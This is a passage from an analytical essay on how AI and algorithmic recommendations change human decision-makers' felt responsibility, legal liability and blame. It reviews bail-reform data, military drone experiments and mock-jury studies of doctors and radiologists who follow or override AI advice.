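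In one of their examples, the judge and the program each get a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The program recommends jail if its number is above 0.5. With the costs in the table, the judge's errors cost 0.375 on average if she decides alone and about 0.19 if she gets recommendations without penalties. The penalties raise the cost to about 0.23, which removes a fifth of the benefit, but the judge still does much better with the advice than without it. The advice could do more harm than good if the program had far less information than the judge and the penalties were very large.

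People can do better with advice in practice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, the same two researchers asked 1,083 people to decide whether to hire imaginary applicants. Those without recommendations were right 69.5% of the time, compared with 76% to 82% for those given one of four recommendation programs. But the participants faced no risk of a lawsuit or audit, so they may have felt little pressure to agree with the program.

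The penalty matters most when a decision is difficult. A judge who is certain about a defendant doesn't expect to make an error, so an extra penalty for errors has no effect on her. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a variant in which overriding is penalized even if it turns out well. If that penalty is large enough, people will follow a recommendation that they know is wrong.

### Fear of blame or loss aversion

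The penalty could come from other people. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who has harmed a patient may need to show that she followed accepted practice, and that departing from a recommendation could attract extra scrutiny. They expect such penalties to be heavier for some errors than for others. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody finds out. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but will probably not face a lawsuit.

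The other possible source is loss aversion. Suppose the judge takes the recommended option as her reference point, or baseline, and compares each result with what she would have got by following the advice. If she releases someone against advice and it goes well, she gains c_I by avoiding a needless jailing. If it goes badly, she loses c_II, and she weighs this loss λ times as heavily as a gain. She therefore releases him only if

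p × λ × c_II ≤ (1 − p) × c_I.

This is the same rule as before with Δ_II = (λ − 1) × c_II, and similar reasoning gives Δ_I = (λ − 1) × c_I. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, an error against the advice counts double, and the table's thresholds become about 0.14 and 0.4. The penalties of 2 and 4 I used in the table don't fit any single value of λ, so loss aversion of this kind alone couldn't account for them.

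The model does not depend on which option is an action. It classifies jailing a defendant as safe and hiring someone as risky, although both are actions. A judge who jails a defendant on the program's advice avoids the penalty, but the model doesn't specify whether she feels that she acted. The later paper calls whatever people decide without a recommendation their "active decision", even if they decide not to hire. This is only a choice of words, though it fits the idea that following advice is somehow passive.

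It is unclear whether the infected patient's procedure should be labeled safe or risky. It carries the lower risk of brain damage, but it could also injure someone who would otherwise have been fine. Applying the model to him requires a further assumption about how the penalty for overriding the recommendation combines with the doctor's reluctance to cause harm by acting.

### Three hypotheses

There are at least three plausible assumptions.

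Under *replacement*, the recommended option becomes the doctor's baseline instead of inaction. This is full reclassification, in which withholding a recommended procedure also comes to feel like intervening.

Replacement requires that inaction was her baseline to begin with. Baron and Ritov found some support for this when they reanalysed Spranca and colleagues' data on the infected patient. People preferred doing nothing more strongly when treatment and omission both carried the 20% risk than when both carried the 15% risk. Norm theory implies this result if people measure actions from the omission, but it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Baron and Ritov also suggest that most of their own findings could come from a simple rule against actions that make things worse than not acting would. A doctor who used this rule might still treat the procedure as an action whatever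 the program recommended.

Under *addition*, she still dislikes causing harm by acting, and she also dislikes departing from advice. Performing a recommended procedure feels as much like an action as it did before, but withholding it now means departing from advice. Schweitzer's finding that people can favour omissions and the status quo independently is an older example of two such preferences coexisting.

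Under *shared cause*, the doctor sees the procedure as her own action but regards the program as partly responsible for the result. She can share responsibility with the program only if she followed its advice. But other people may not hold her much less responsible because of the program. In *AIHR in AI-Human teams*, the tendency to hold people more responsible when their teammate was an AI outweighed the usual readiness to blame the AI.

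### Why her choice doesn't settle the matter

Some invented numbers show how the hypotheses apply to the running example. Suppose brain damage costs the doctor 1, plus another 0.5 if she caused it by acting. Without advice, treating has an expected cost of 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225 and withholding treatment has an expected cost of 0.20. She therefore withholds it, even though treating is safer. (Most of Spranca and colleagues' subjects were less biased than this.)

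The program then recommends the procedure. Under both addition and replacement, departing from the advice adds 0.5 to the loss from any damage. Under replacement, she also stops counting the procedure as an action, so its extra 0.5 disappears. Under shared cause, I assume that following the advice reduces the loss from any damage by 0.3.

| | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of withholding | What she does |
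|---|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225 | 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.20 | Withholds |
| **Addition** | 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225 | 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30 | Treats |
| **Replacement** | 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.15 | 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30 | Treats |
| **Shared cause** | 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18 | 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.20 | Treats |

She treats the patient under all three hypotheses. Someone who saw her change her mind would know that the advice had influenced her, but not whether she felt she was doing nothing.

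The advice also leads her to the safer option, even though the program provides no information. This is consistent with Proposition 2, which assumes that the decision-maker would otherwise weigh the two errors correctly. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that a penalty for overriding may help if she weighed them incorrectly to begin with, and a doctor with omission bias is an example.

Varying the risk of the procedure wouldn't help much to tell the hypotheses apart, because nobody knows how large the penalties are. With these numbers, the doctor would accept a risk of up to about 13% without advice, 17% under shared cause, 20% under addition and 30% under replacement. But addition would also give a limit of 30% with a penalty of 1.25 instead of 0.5.

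Advice not to treat the patient would distinguish the hypotheses somewhat better. It shouldn't affect the doctor's choice under replacement, since inaction was already her baseline, but it should make her more reluctant to treat under addition or shared cause. So if uninformative advice against treatment made doctors more reluctant to treat, replacement couldn't be the whole explanation. Addition and shared cause would still be hard to tell apart, because both predict this reluctance.

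McLaughlin and Spiess's mathematics contains an example of this problem. In their basic model, a judge who makes an error by following advice bears the full ordinary penalty for it. In the version based on loss aversion, she compares the result with what following the advice would have given her, so the same error doesn't register as a loss. Those would be very different experiences, but McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the two versions lead to the same decisions.

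### Ratings after harm

A better test is to ask how responsible the doctor is once the patient has suffered brain damage. Doctors could rate themselves, or other people could rate them. Either way, the experiment needs a control group in which the doctor received no advice, so that each doctor who received advice can be compared with one who did the same thing without it.

If ratings of responsibility follow the costs in the illustration, they should look like this:

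| What the doctor did | No advice | Addition | Shared cause | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Treated, as the program recommended** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| **Withheld treatment against its advice** | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| **Withheld treatment, as it recommended** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| **Treated against its advice** | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under addition, doctors who overrode the program get higher ratings than the control group, and those who followed it get the same ratings. Under shared cause, doctors who followed the program get lower ratings than the control group, and those who overrode it get the same ratings. Under replacement, ratings fall only for doctors who treated on the program's advice and rise only for those who withheld treatment against it. Ratings don't change under replacement when the program recommends no treatment, because that was already the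 doctor's baseline.

The last two rows are needed to distinguish replacement from a combination of addition and shared cause, which could both be true. Suppose overriding adds 0.5 and following subtracts 0.5. A doctor who treats on advice then scores 1.0 and one who withholds treatment against advice scores 1.5, the same as under replacement. The predictions differ only when the program recommends withholding treatment. The combination then gives 0.5 for doctors who follow the advice and 2.0 for those who override it, while replacement leaves each group's score the same as in the control.

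The story must also include a real omission. If both options were the same kind of action, replacement and shared cause would both lower the followers' ratings and leave the overriders' ratings unchanged. The chemotherapy trial in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* has this limitation because the physician gives either a standard or a non-standard dose. It also has no group without advice. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the mock-jury experiment on the missed brain bleed included a group without AI, but the radiologist's failure was an omission in every version.

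The ratings could also be misleading if people take a recommendation as evidence that the procedure was the right choice, and then blame a doctor who overrode it for ignoring that evidence. This would look like addition even if nobody minded the departure itself. The story should therefore make clear that the doctor already knew both risks and that the program had no further information, though some readers may not believe it.

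The other problem is that real doctors make their own choices, and the advice may persuade some reluctant doctors to treat. These doctors may feel especially bad if the patient is injured, which would raise the average among those who treated on advice and could hide any relief the advice gave the others. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the decision in a story and randomly assigning people to read different versions. But such studies measure how people judge a character or imagine they would feel, which may differ from how responsible a doctor feels after harming a patient.

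### An experiment on selfish advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, ran a non-medical experiment with the right kind of control group. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon offset scheme. The points were worth real money. Some first read advice to make the selfish or the generous choice, written by either another person or the language model GPT-4.

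Another 633 people, a representative US sample, then judged every combination of advice and choice. They knew which option the advice favoured and whether it came from a person or an AI, but didn't read the advice itself. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the person who made the choice.

On average, they spent 5.41 points on punishing a selfish person who had received no advice. They spent less (4.34) if the person had followed selfish advice and more (6.12) if the person had rejected generous advice. This pattern looks like a mixture of shared cause and addition.

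People even spent slightly more on punishing a generous person who had gone against advice to be selfish, an average of 2.21 points when the advice came from the AI compared with 1.92 when there was no advice. It's hard to see what this person did wrong apart from ignoring the advice, so the result gives some support to a separate penalty for overriding. My illustration uses a fixed penalty, but here the increase over the no-advice cases was about 0.3 points for generous people who overrode the AI and about 0.6 points for selfish people who did.

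The evidence for shared cause is less convincing. Participants considered selfish people more responsible if they had followed an AI than if they had followed a human, but punished them equally (4.33 and 4.35 points). If participants had punished followers less because the adviser shared the responsibility, they should have punished those who followed the AI more than those who followed a human. Leib and colleagues had instead expected advice to matter because selfishness would seem less intentional after selfish advice and more intentional after generous advice. This could explain why participants punished followers less and overriders more, even if they neither divided responsibility with the adviser nor disliked overriding itself.

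The experiment can't test replacement, because everyone had to pick one of two options and doing nothing wasn't possible. Some of the leniency towards followers might even have come from a sense that they had just gone along with the advice. The experiment also measured how much strangers wanted to punish a selfish choice, and the people who made those choices may have felt differently about their own part in them.

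## What following does to felt responsibility

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation can change a decision without giving the decision-maker any new information. This is hard to check because most programs deliver a prediction and a recommendation together. Kentucky's bail courts are an exception because judges there already had risk levels when a law added recommendations in June 2011. They were in much the same position as the doctor who knew both risks before she saw the program's recommendation.

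### Bail in Kentucky

Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to set money bail or release the defendant without payment. The officer could also mention the defendant's risk level, but judges did not hear the score behind it. The score came from a checklist mostly about the defendant's criminal record, with up to 5 points counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high.

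The 2011 law recommended lenient bail, meaning release without payment, for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. The recommendation for lenient bail covered 90% of cases, while only 32% had received it before the law.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, while the checklist stayed the same. Her first method, *differences-in-differences*, compares how two groups changed over time. The rate of lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but showed no similar rise for high-risk defendants. If judges had become more lenient for some general reason, high-risk defendants should have benefited too.

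The law was about 150 pages long and made other changes too. It told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out. A harder problem is that it also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have become more lenient because they were hearing "low risk" for the first time, so the 50% could include the effect of this information as well as that of the recommendation.

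Her second method, *differences-in-discontinuities*, compares defendants just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. A defendant who scores 13 is much like one who scores 14, but only the first got the recommendation. After the law, being on the moderate side raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Part of that gap had other causes, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the line were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 points as the estimated effect of the recommendation.

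That figure still includes some effect of judges newly hearing the risk level. To correct for this, Albright turned to the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. If L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the effect of the recommendation alone is

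6.2 − 0.2 × L.

The gap of 6.5 points before the law means L can't be more than about 8.1, so the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in these marginal cases. The correction is rough because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

In a simpler test, she also looked at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. A judge can easily see that these defendants are low risk without a checklist, but their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is probably the best evidence that the recommendation did more than give judges information.

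### Why the judges may have changed

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made judges less liable for their mistakes. The mistake everyone can see is releasing someone who then commits a crime. A lenient recommendation protects a judge who makes that mistake, because she can point out that she did what the legislature recommended.

McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty works differently, by making a mistake worse for the decision-maker when it goes *against* a recommendation. In Kentucky, it would have fallen on judges who overrode a recommendation and wrongly jailed someone, a mistake hardly anyone could have caught. If the judges were worried about what other people would say, relief for following a recommendation fits the results better than a penalty for overriding one. Albright concludes more broadly, in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, that recommendations change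 "the cost of certain decisions".

Another possible explanation is that, because the recommendation came from the state legislature, a judge may have read it as a statement of how lenient the state wanted its courts to be, rather than as information about the defendant. Having to give a reason might also have discouraged some judges from setting money bail, even if two words were enough.

Court records don't include how responsible anyone felt. Albright cites a news report that after a bail reform in New York, judges said they released people only "because the law forced them to". A judge who says this might sincerely feel that the release wasn't her doing, or she might just be trying to avoid blame.

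It's also unclear which bail decision is the omission. Lenient bail could be one because the judge refrains from imposing a condition, but it could also be an action because the defendant is already in jail when the officer phones, and releasing him changes his situation. If lenient bail is an omission, the judges were following advice to do less, and we can explain why it felt acceptable without supposing that they reclassified it. If it's an action, they may have come to see it as inaction, or they may have known they were acting and worried less about it. A recommendation to set money bail would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the law didn't include one.

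### Asking people how responsible they feel

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators. They repeatedly decided whether to attack a group of enemies, sometimes with civilians, allies or infrastructure at risk. They made these decisions with and without an AI, which gave its recommendation after they had looked at the scenario. After each decision they saw a picture of a good or bad outcome and rated how responsible they felt for the decision, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

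The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it (p = 0.002). The effect size is large by the usual conventions (partial eta-squared = 0.25), but it measures the drop relative to the variation in people's answers, not the length of the scale. A drop of about six points is small on a 200-point scale, and people who had the AI's advice still felt mostly responsible.

Giving people 4 seconds to decide instead of 15 also lowered the ratings, from 73.3 to 70.8. Time pressure doesn't give anyone else a share in the decision, so people may feel less responsible because they have thought less. If so, an AI could lower felt responsibility just by reducing how much people think.

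The same group's earlier pilot study, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), compared a recommendation with information alone. In it, 31 cadets looked at a radar grid showing groups of allies and sometimes an enemy. If they held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. If they attacked, they had a 10% to 50% chance, depending on the distance, of killing 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby.

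In one block of trials, the display only marked the area around the enemy. In another, it also had a scale showing how risky an attack would be. In a third, it replaced the scale with a yes-or-no recommendation based on which choice would kill fewer allies on average. For example, a 20% chance of killing 20 allies means an expected loss of four, which is less than five, so the system would recommend attacking.

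The cadets rated their responsibility once at the end of each block, on the same scale from −100 to 100:

| What the display added | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| **Nothing beyond the marked area** | 84.1 |
| **A risk scale** | 71.7 |
| **A recommendation** | 58.6 |

The pilot's drop from 84.1 to 58.6 is much bigger than the one in the 2025 experiment. But the risk scale alone produced about half of it, and the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.065). The pilot is therefore better evidence that help from a system lowers felt responsibility than that a recommendation lowers it further.

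How often the cadets attacked didn't differ significantly across the three blocks. They chose the option with the lower expected loss slightly more often with the recommendation than with the risk scale (95.8% against 92.6%). So felt responsibility can fall a good deal while decisions hardly change. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports a similar result in a study of self-driving cars. People generally accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency didn't significantly affect whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

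Both military experiments asked people how responsible they felt for their decisions, so neither would detect a difference between feeling responsible for a decision and feeling responsible for its outcome. A doctor, for example, might feel fully responsible for deciding to treat and still not regard the patient's brain damage as her own doing, or the reverse.

### Judging time instead of responsibility

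People may also give the answer they think they ought to give. To get around this, some researchers use an effect called *intentional binding*. The time between an action and its result seems shorter to people who acted voluntarily than to people who were passive. Longer estimates of that time therefore suggest a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of causing things through one's own actions.

In the pilot, the cadets heard a tone shortly after confirming each decision and estimated the delay. If the recommendation had made the key press feel less like their own action, the delay should have seemed longer. The type of display made no significant difference to their estimates (p = 0.50), even though the same cadets said they felt less responsible.

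This is some evidence against reclassification, since the cadets apparently still experienced pressing the key as something they did. It isn't strong evidence, because a study of 31 people could easily miss a modest effect. The estimates also concerned a harmless tone, and a cadet could feel that she caused the tone without feeling that she caused the deaths.

Automation can weaken binding when the computer does more of the work. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian and colleagues, 2012), people steered a simulated aircraft around other planes. Each maneuver involved choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review of this research, people's time estimates rose steadily as the computer took over more of the procedure. A program that only advises the doctor takes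 over at most the first step, so the flight results apply better to a pump that starts by itself than to such a program.

Orders can also weaken felt responsibility, even when the person still carries out the act. In *Only giving orders?*, people pressed one of two keys, one of which delivered a shock. They rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely and 41% when they obeyed another participant, a very large difference (1.37 standard deviations). Under orders, they also judged the interval between the keypress and its outcome to be longer, which is usually taken as a sign of a weaker sense of control. The orders therefore probably changed how they experienced the act as well as what they were willing to tell the researchers.

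People can evidently feel much less responsible for something they do with their own hands, but the effect was largest when they were following orders. The orders lowered the ratings by nearly half the length of the scale, while the recommendation in the pilot lowered them by about an eighth and the AI in the 2025 experiment by about 3%. The comparison is only approximate because the tasks were different, but optional advice is unlikely to feel much like an order.

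### Three reasons to feel less responsible

Following advice could lower the doctor's felt responsibility in at least three ways. She might feel that she didn't act and only let the recommendation stand. She might accept that she acted but regard the program as a joint cause of the result. Or she might expect other people to blame her less, and come to see her own part as smaller. (These feelings could be mistaken. *Rethinking personhood and agency* discusses people who excuse a harmful outcome by saying that "the system decided" and lose sight of their own responsibility.)

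A person can expect less blame without feeling less responsible. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) draw a related distinction between responsibility, which people can take on themselves and which has more to do with doing, and accountability, which others impose. Albright's explanation fits a judge who feels that each release is entirely her own doing as well as it fits one who has stopped feeling responsible.

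An experiment could tell the three apart by changing the situation:

- If the doctor feels that she didn't act, advice should lower her felt responsibility mainly when following it means doing something, as the replacement hypothesis predicts.
- If the program is a joint cause, following it should make her feel less responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. Expecting less blame should matter only for bad ones.
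- If she is thinking about blame, advice should stop making a difference once she is certain that nobody will find out what she chose.

The 2025 military experiment included both good and bad outcomes, so it would allow the second test, but Salatino and colleagues report the AI's effect averaged over both.

In the delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the last flight crashed whatever people chose, and everyone then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and the developer's. People whom the AI had left with a single option felt less responsible and felt that they knew less about what was going on, but they didn't hold the developer any more responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude that ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't change either, although one comparison was statistically significant.

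So people seem to have given up some of their own responsibility without clearly passing it to anybody else. A shared cause doesn't explain this very well, at least if people think of responsibility as a fixed amount to divide up. Fear of blame doesn't either, because the participants were in an online simulation with no employer or court to answer to, though they may have brought their everyday habits of expecting blame.

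Felt responsibility was about the same whether the AI had left people with two, four or six options. A doctor whose program recommends the procedure still has two real options, so she is more like these people than those left with only one. If felt responsibility depends on having a real choice, advice alone may have little effect on it.

The studies differ in which of the three reasons they could detect:

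| Study | Feeling that one didn't act | Sharing the cause | Expecting less blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright, bail decisions | No | No | Partly: the decisions fit it, but they also fit deference to the legislature |
| Salatino and colleagues, 2025 experiment | No | No, because good and bad outcomes are combined | No, for the same reason |
| Salatino and colleagues, 2023 pilot | Indirectly, from time estimates | No | No |
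| Faas and colleagues, delivery drone | Partly, from ratings of one's own causal role | Partly, from separate ratings of the AI and developer | Only by making it less likely |
| *Only giving orders?* | Indirectly, from time estimates, but for orders | No | No |

Asking more questions may not fill the gaps. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 people about a fictional legal reviewer who worked with an AI. Ratings of whether the decision was the reviewer's own correlated strongly (0.81) with ratings of how much control the reviewer had. The questions also partly repeated what the story had told people. Liu and Li concluded that the ratings couldn't establish two separate mechanisms. Doctors rating themselves might find it just as hard to separate "I didn't really do it" from "it wasn't only me".

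### The missing comparison

None of these experiments reports felt responsibility separately for people who acted as advised, refrained as advised, acted against advice and refrained against advice. So they don't show whether a doctor who treats a patient on a program's advice feels as though she did nothing, or feels that she treated the patient but is slightly less responsible than she would have been without the advice.

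The military task could supply the comparison with little change. In the pilot, the system recommended attacking on some trials and holding fire on others, and in the 2025 experiment, participants gave a rating after every decision. If an experiment had both features and included some trials without advice, researchers could sort the ratings by what the system recommended and what the person did, then compare them with the predictions of addition, replacement and shared cause.

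Holding fire would also have to be a way of doing nothing. In both experiments, people pressed a key to hold fire, and in the pilot they pressed it again to confirm. In the 2025 experiment, someone who pressed nothing moved on to the next trial. Holding fire in the pilot was still an omission by the absence test, because the enemy would have killed the five allies if nobody had been at the keyboard. But a person who has pressed a key twice to refrain may feel that she did something, and this could hide the difference the experiment was meant to detect.

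*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people could involve an AI in deciding how much money to give someone else. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. If doctors are similar, a survey might show that those who choose to consult a program feel less responsible than their colleagues, even if the program has no effect on how responsible they feel. To measure the program's effect, researchers would have to decide who gets advice instead of leaving it to the participants.

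In *Split-Second Decisions*, another experiment with military cadets and officers as drone operators, some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. People made these mistakes more often when the AI suggested them than when they decided alone, and they generally felt less responsible with the AI. When it was wrong, however, they seemed to "recalibrate their sense of responsibility". Perhaps those who noticed the error and overrode the AI felt that the decision was theirs alone. Or perhaps those who followed it felt guilty afterwards, which would mean that following a program's advice comforts people only while the advice seems reasonable.

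## How jurors and courts treat following and rejecting advice

A doctor can feel that she merely let a recommendation stand and still lose a lawsuit over the result. Jurors and judges usually assess her conduct after something has gone wrong, and they may not see it as she does. Real negligence cases about medical AI are too rare to study, so researchers have tested people's reactions to hypothetical ones. Courts have long experience of deciding what counts as an omission, but mostly in cases that don't involve computers.

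### Two doses of a cancer drug

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which a representative sample of 2,000 US adults judged a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital routinely uses an AI system that recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug. In some versions, the system recommends the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks, and in others it recommends a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose.

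The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023, as they report in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Besides US adults, they recruited German adults and physicians from four German academic hospitals. American juries choose between experts hired by the two sides, whereas German courts appoint their own experts and rely on them heavily, so the physicians' opinions are a better guide to what would happen in a German case. These are the average ratings from members of the public:

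| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted advice to give the standard dose** | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| **Rejected advice to give the standard dose** | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| **Accepted advice to give the nonstandard dose** | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| **Rejected advice to give the nonstandard dose** | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

In 2020, rejecting standard advice lowered the doctor's rating by 1.90 points (1.14 standard deviations), while rejecting nonstandard advice lowered it by only 0.54 points (0.31 standard deviations). Among US adults in 2023, rejecting standard advice lowered the rating by 0.71 points (about 0.44 standard deviations). Rejecting nonstandard advice lowered it by 0.13 points, which is small enough that Tacconelli and colleagues treat the ratings for following and rejecting that advice as equivalent.

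These comparisons mix two things, because a doctor who rejects the advice also gives a different dose. Suppose going against the AI costs her *a* points and departing from standard care costs her *s* points. A doctor who rejects standard advice does both, so she loses *a* + *s*. A doctor who rejects nonstandard advice goes against the AI but returns to standard care, so she loses only *a* − *s*. For the 2020 figures, this gives

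a + s = 1.90 and a − s = 0.54,

so *a* is 1.22 and *s* is 0.68. The two costs really do seem to add up in this way. The standard dose earned 1.22 points more when the AI had recommended it (5.77 against 4.55), and so did the nonstandard dose (5.09 against 3.87).

The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| Who judged the doctor | Cost of going against the AI | Cost of departing from standard care |
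|---|---|---|
| **US adults, 2020** | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| **US adults, 2023** | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| **German adults, 2023** | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| **German physicians, 2023–24** | About 0.5 | About 0.2 |

In 2023, US adults penalized doctors for rejecting AI advice only about a third as much as they had in 2020. Tobia and colleagues had expected the opposite, that jurors would give doctors more credit for accepting AI advice as its use became more common. Two surveys aren't enough to show why the effect shrank, but the 2020 figures are probably a poor guide to how strongly jurors would react now.

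German adults cared more about standard care than about the AI, while the physicians seem to have cared more about the AI. The physicians were also more lenient overall, giving an average of 6.03 to a doctor who accepted standard advice and 5.31 to one who rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three of their groups considered both the advice and standard care, but this is less certain for the physicians. The effect of standard care wasn't statistically significant among them (p = 0.23), so a simple preference for following the AI explains their answers about as well. With only 248 physicians in the analysis, the experiment could also have missed a real effect.

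### Standard care as a second baseline

Ordinary omission bias can't explain why people thought less of a doctor who rejected the AI's advice, because giving 900 mg of a drug and giving 4,500 mg are both actions. People must have been responding to the departure from the advice, or to something that came with it.

Standard care is a second baseline, alongside the AI's recommendation. When the AI recommends the standard dose, a doctor who gives the nonstandard dose departs from both. When the AI recommends the nonstandard dose, she departs from one baseline whichever dose she gives, so the penalty for rejecting the advice and the penalty for departing from standard care partly offset each other. Among US adults in 2023, they offset each other almost completely.

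Most participants seem to have used both the AI's recommendation and standard care as baselines for judging the doctor. Tobia and colleagues checked whether participants had instead split into two camps, one that cared only about the AI and one that cared only about standard care. A split would have produced two clusters of ratings whenever the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, because one camp would approve of the doctor and the other would disapprove, but the ratings had a single peak. In addition, 77% of participants rated the importance of both considerations at or above the middle of the scale.

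Standard care still mattered when there was a recommendation, which counts against the idea that a recommendation replaces whatever baseline people had before. But the replacement hypothesis is about inaction as the baseline, and people might hold on to a professional standard more firmly than to inaction.

As Tobia and colleagues point out, the AI's advice turned out to be wrong for the patient whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever she rejected it. Participants who read about a rejection were therefore judging a doctor who had ignored good advice, and they might have been just as critical if she had ignored the same advice in a textbook. A version of the study in which either dose caused the same harm would help separate participants' dislike of overriding the AI from their dislike of a doctor choosing the wrong dose when the right one was on the screen.

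Participants also rated how likely it was that most physicians would have made the same decision, and their answers followed the same pattern as their ratings of reasonableness. So a recommendation seems to change what people think doctors normally do. This fits norm theory, which holds that people react more strongly to unusual choices. This explanation doesn't require people to see accepting advice as an omission.

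Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law, which favours standard care, would discourage doctors from accepting unusual advice from an AI. The experiments suggest that accepting unusual advice is somewhat riskier legally than accepting standard advice, at least when lay jurors decide. But a doctor who receives unusual advice doesn't reduce her legal risk by rejecting it. Neither experiment included a doctor without an AI, so they can't show whether accepting advice lowers a doctor's risk or rejecting advice raises it.

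### The missed brain bleed

The mock-jury experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues did include that comparison. More than 1,300 people judged cases in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Missing the chest abnormality delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. Each case had five versions. One didn't involve AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and the case was presented with or without information about how often the AI made mistakes.

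According to Brown University, where Bernstein works, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did. When the AI had found it, nearly three quarters did. Compared with having no AI, support for the patient was about 6 percentage points lower when the radiologist agreed with the AI and about 17 points higher when she disagreed with it.

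This result fits the addition hypothesis better than shared cause. If jurors mainly thought that the AI shared the responsibility, most of the change should have been in the version where it made the same mistake. But the 17 points could still be due to jurors treating the flag as evidence that the bleed was detectable.

Some participants learned the AI's *false omission rate*, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. When the AI had agreed with the radiologist, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes.

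This makes sense for a radiologist who contradicted the AI, since an AI that makes mistakes has less authority, but it makes less sense for one who agreed with it, since agreement with a fallible machine should be a weaker excuse. Perhaps the participants took the figure as a sign that even good readers miss some bleeds. If so, they were using the AI to judge how difficult the scan was rather than to decide who had caused the harm.

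A follow-up experiment by the same team varied how many times the radiologist looked at the scan. In both versions, she overrode the AI and missed the bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found her at fault when she had looked only once, after the AI had flagged the scan as abnormal, compared with 53% when she had looked twice.

The second look helped her, which suggests that jurors were judging how much care she had taken. If they had simply objected to departing from advice, it shouldn't have helped, and it might even have made things worse by giving her more opportunity to change her mind. The 53% is slightly below the 56% from the earlier experiment's version without AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* confirms that both experiments used the same hypothetical case, though with different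 participants.

A second look may also have persuaded jurors that the bleed was hard to see, so this doesn't test only their attitude to overriding the AI. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would help a radiologist when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

### How much responsibility goes to the adviser

In Leib and colleagues' experiment on selfish and generous choices, participants also divided responsibility between the person and the adviser on a scale from 0 (the person was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was fully responsible).

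When the person had followed an AI's advice to be selfish, the average was about 36, so participants still held the person responsible for nearly two thirds of the choice. The average was slightly higher, about 38, when the adviser was human.

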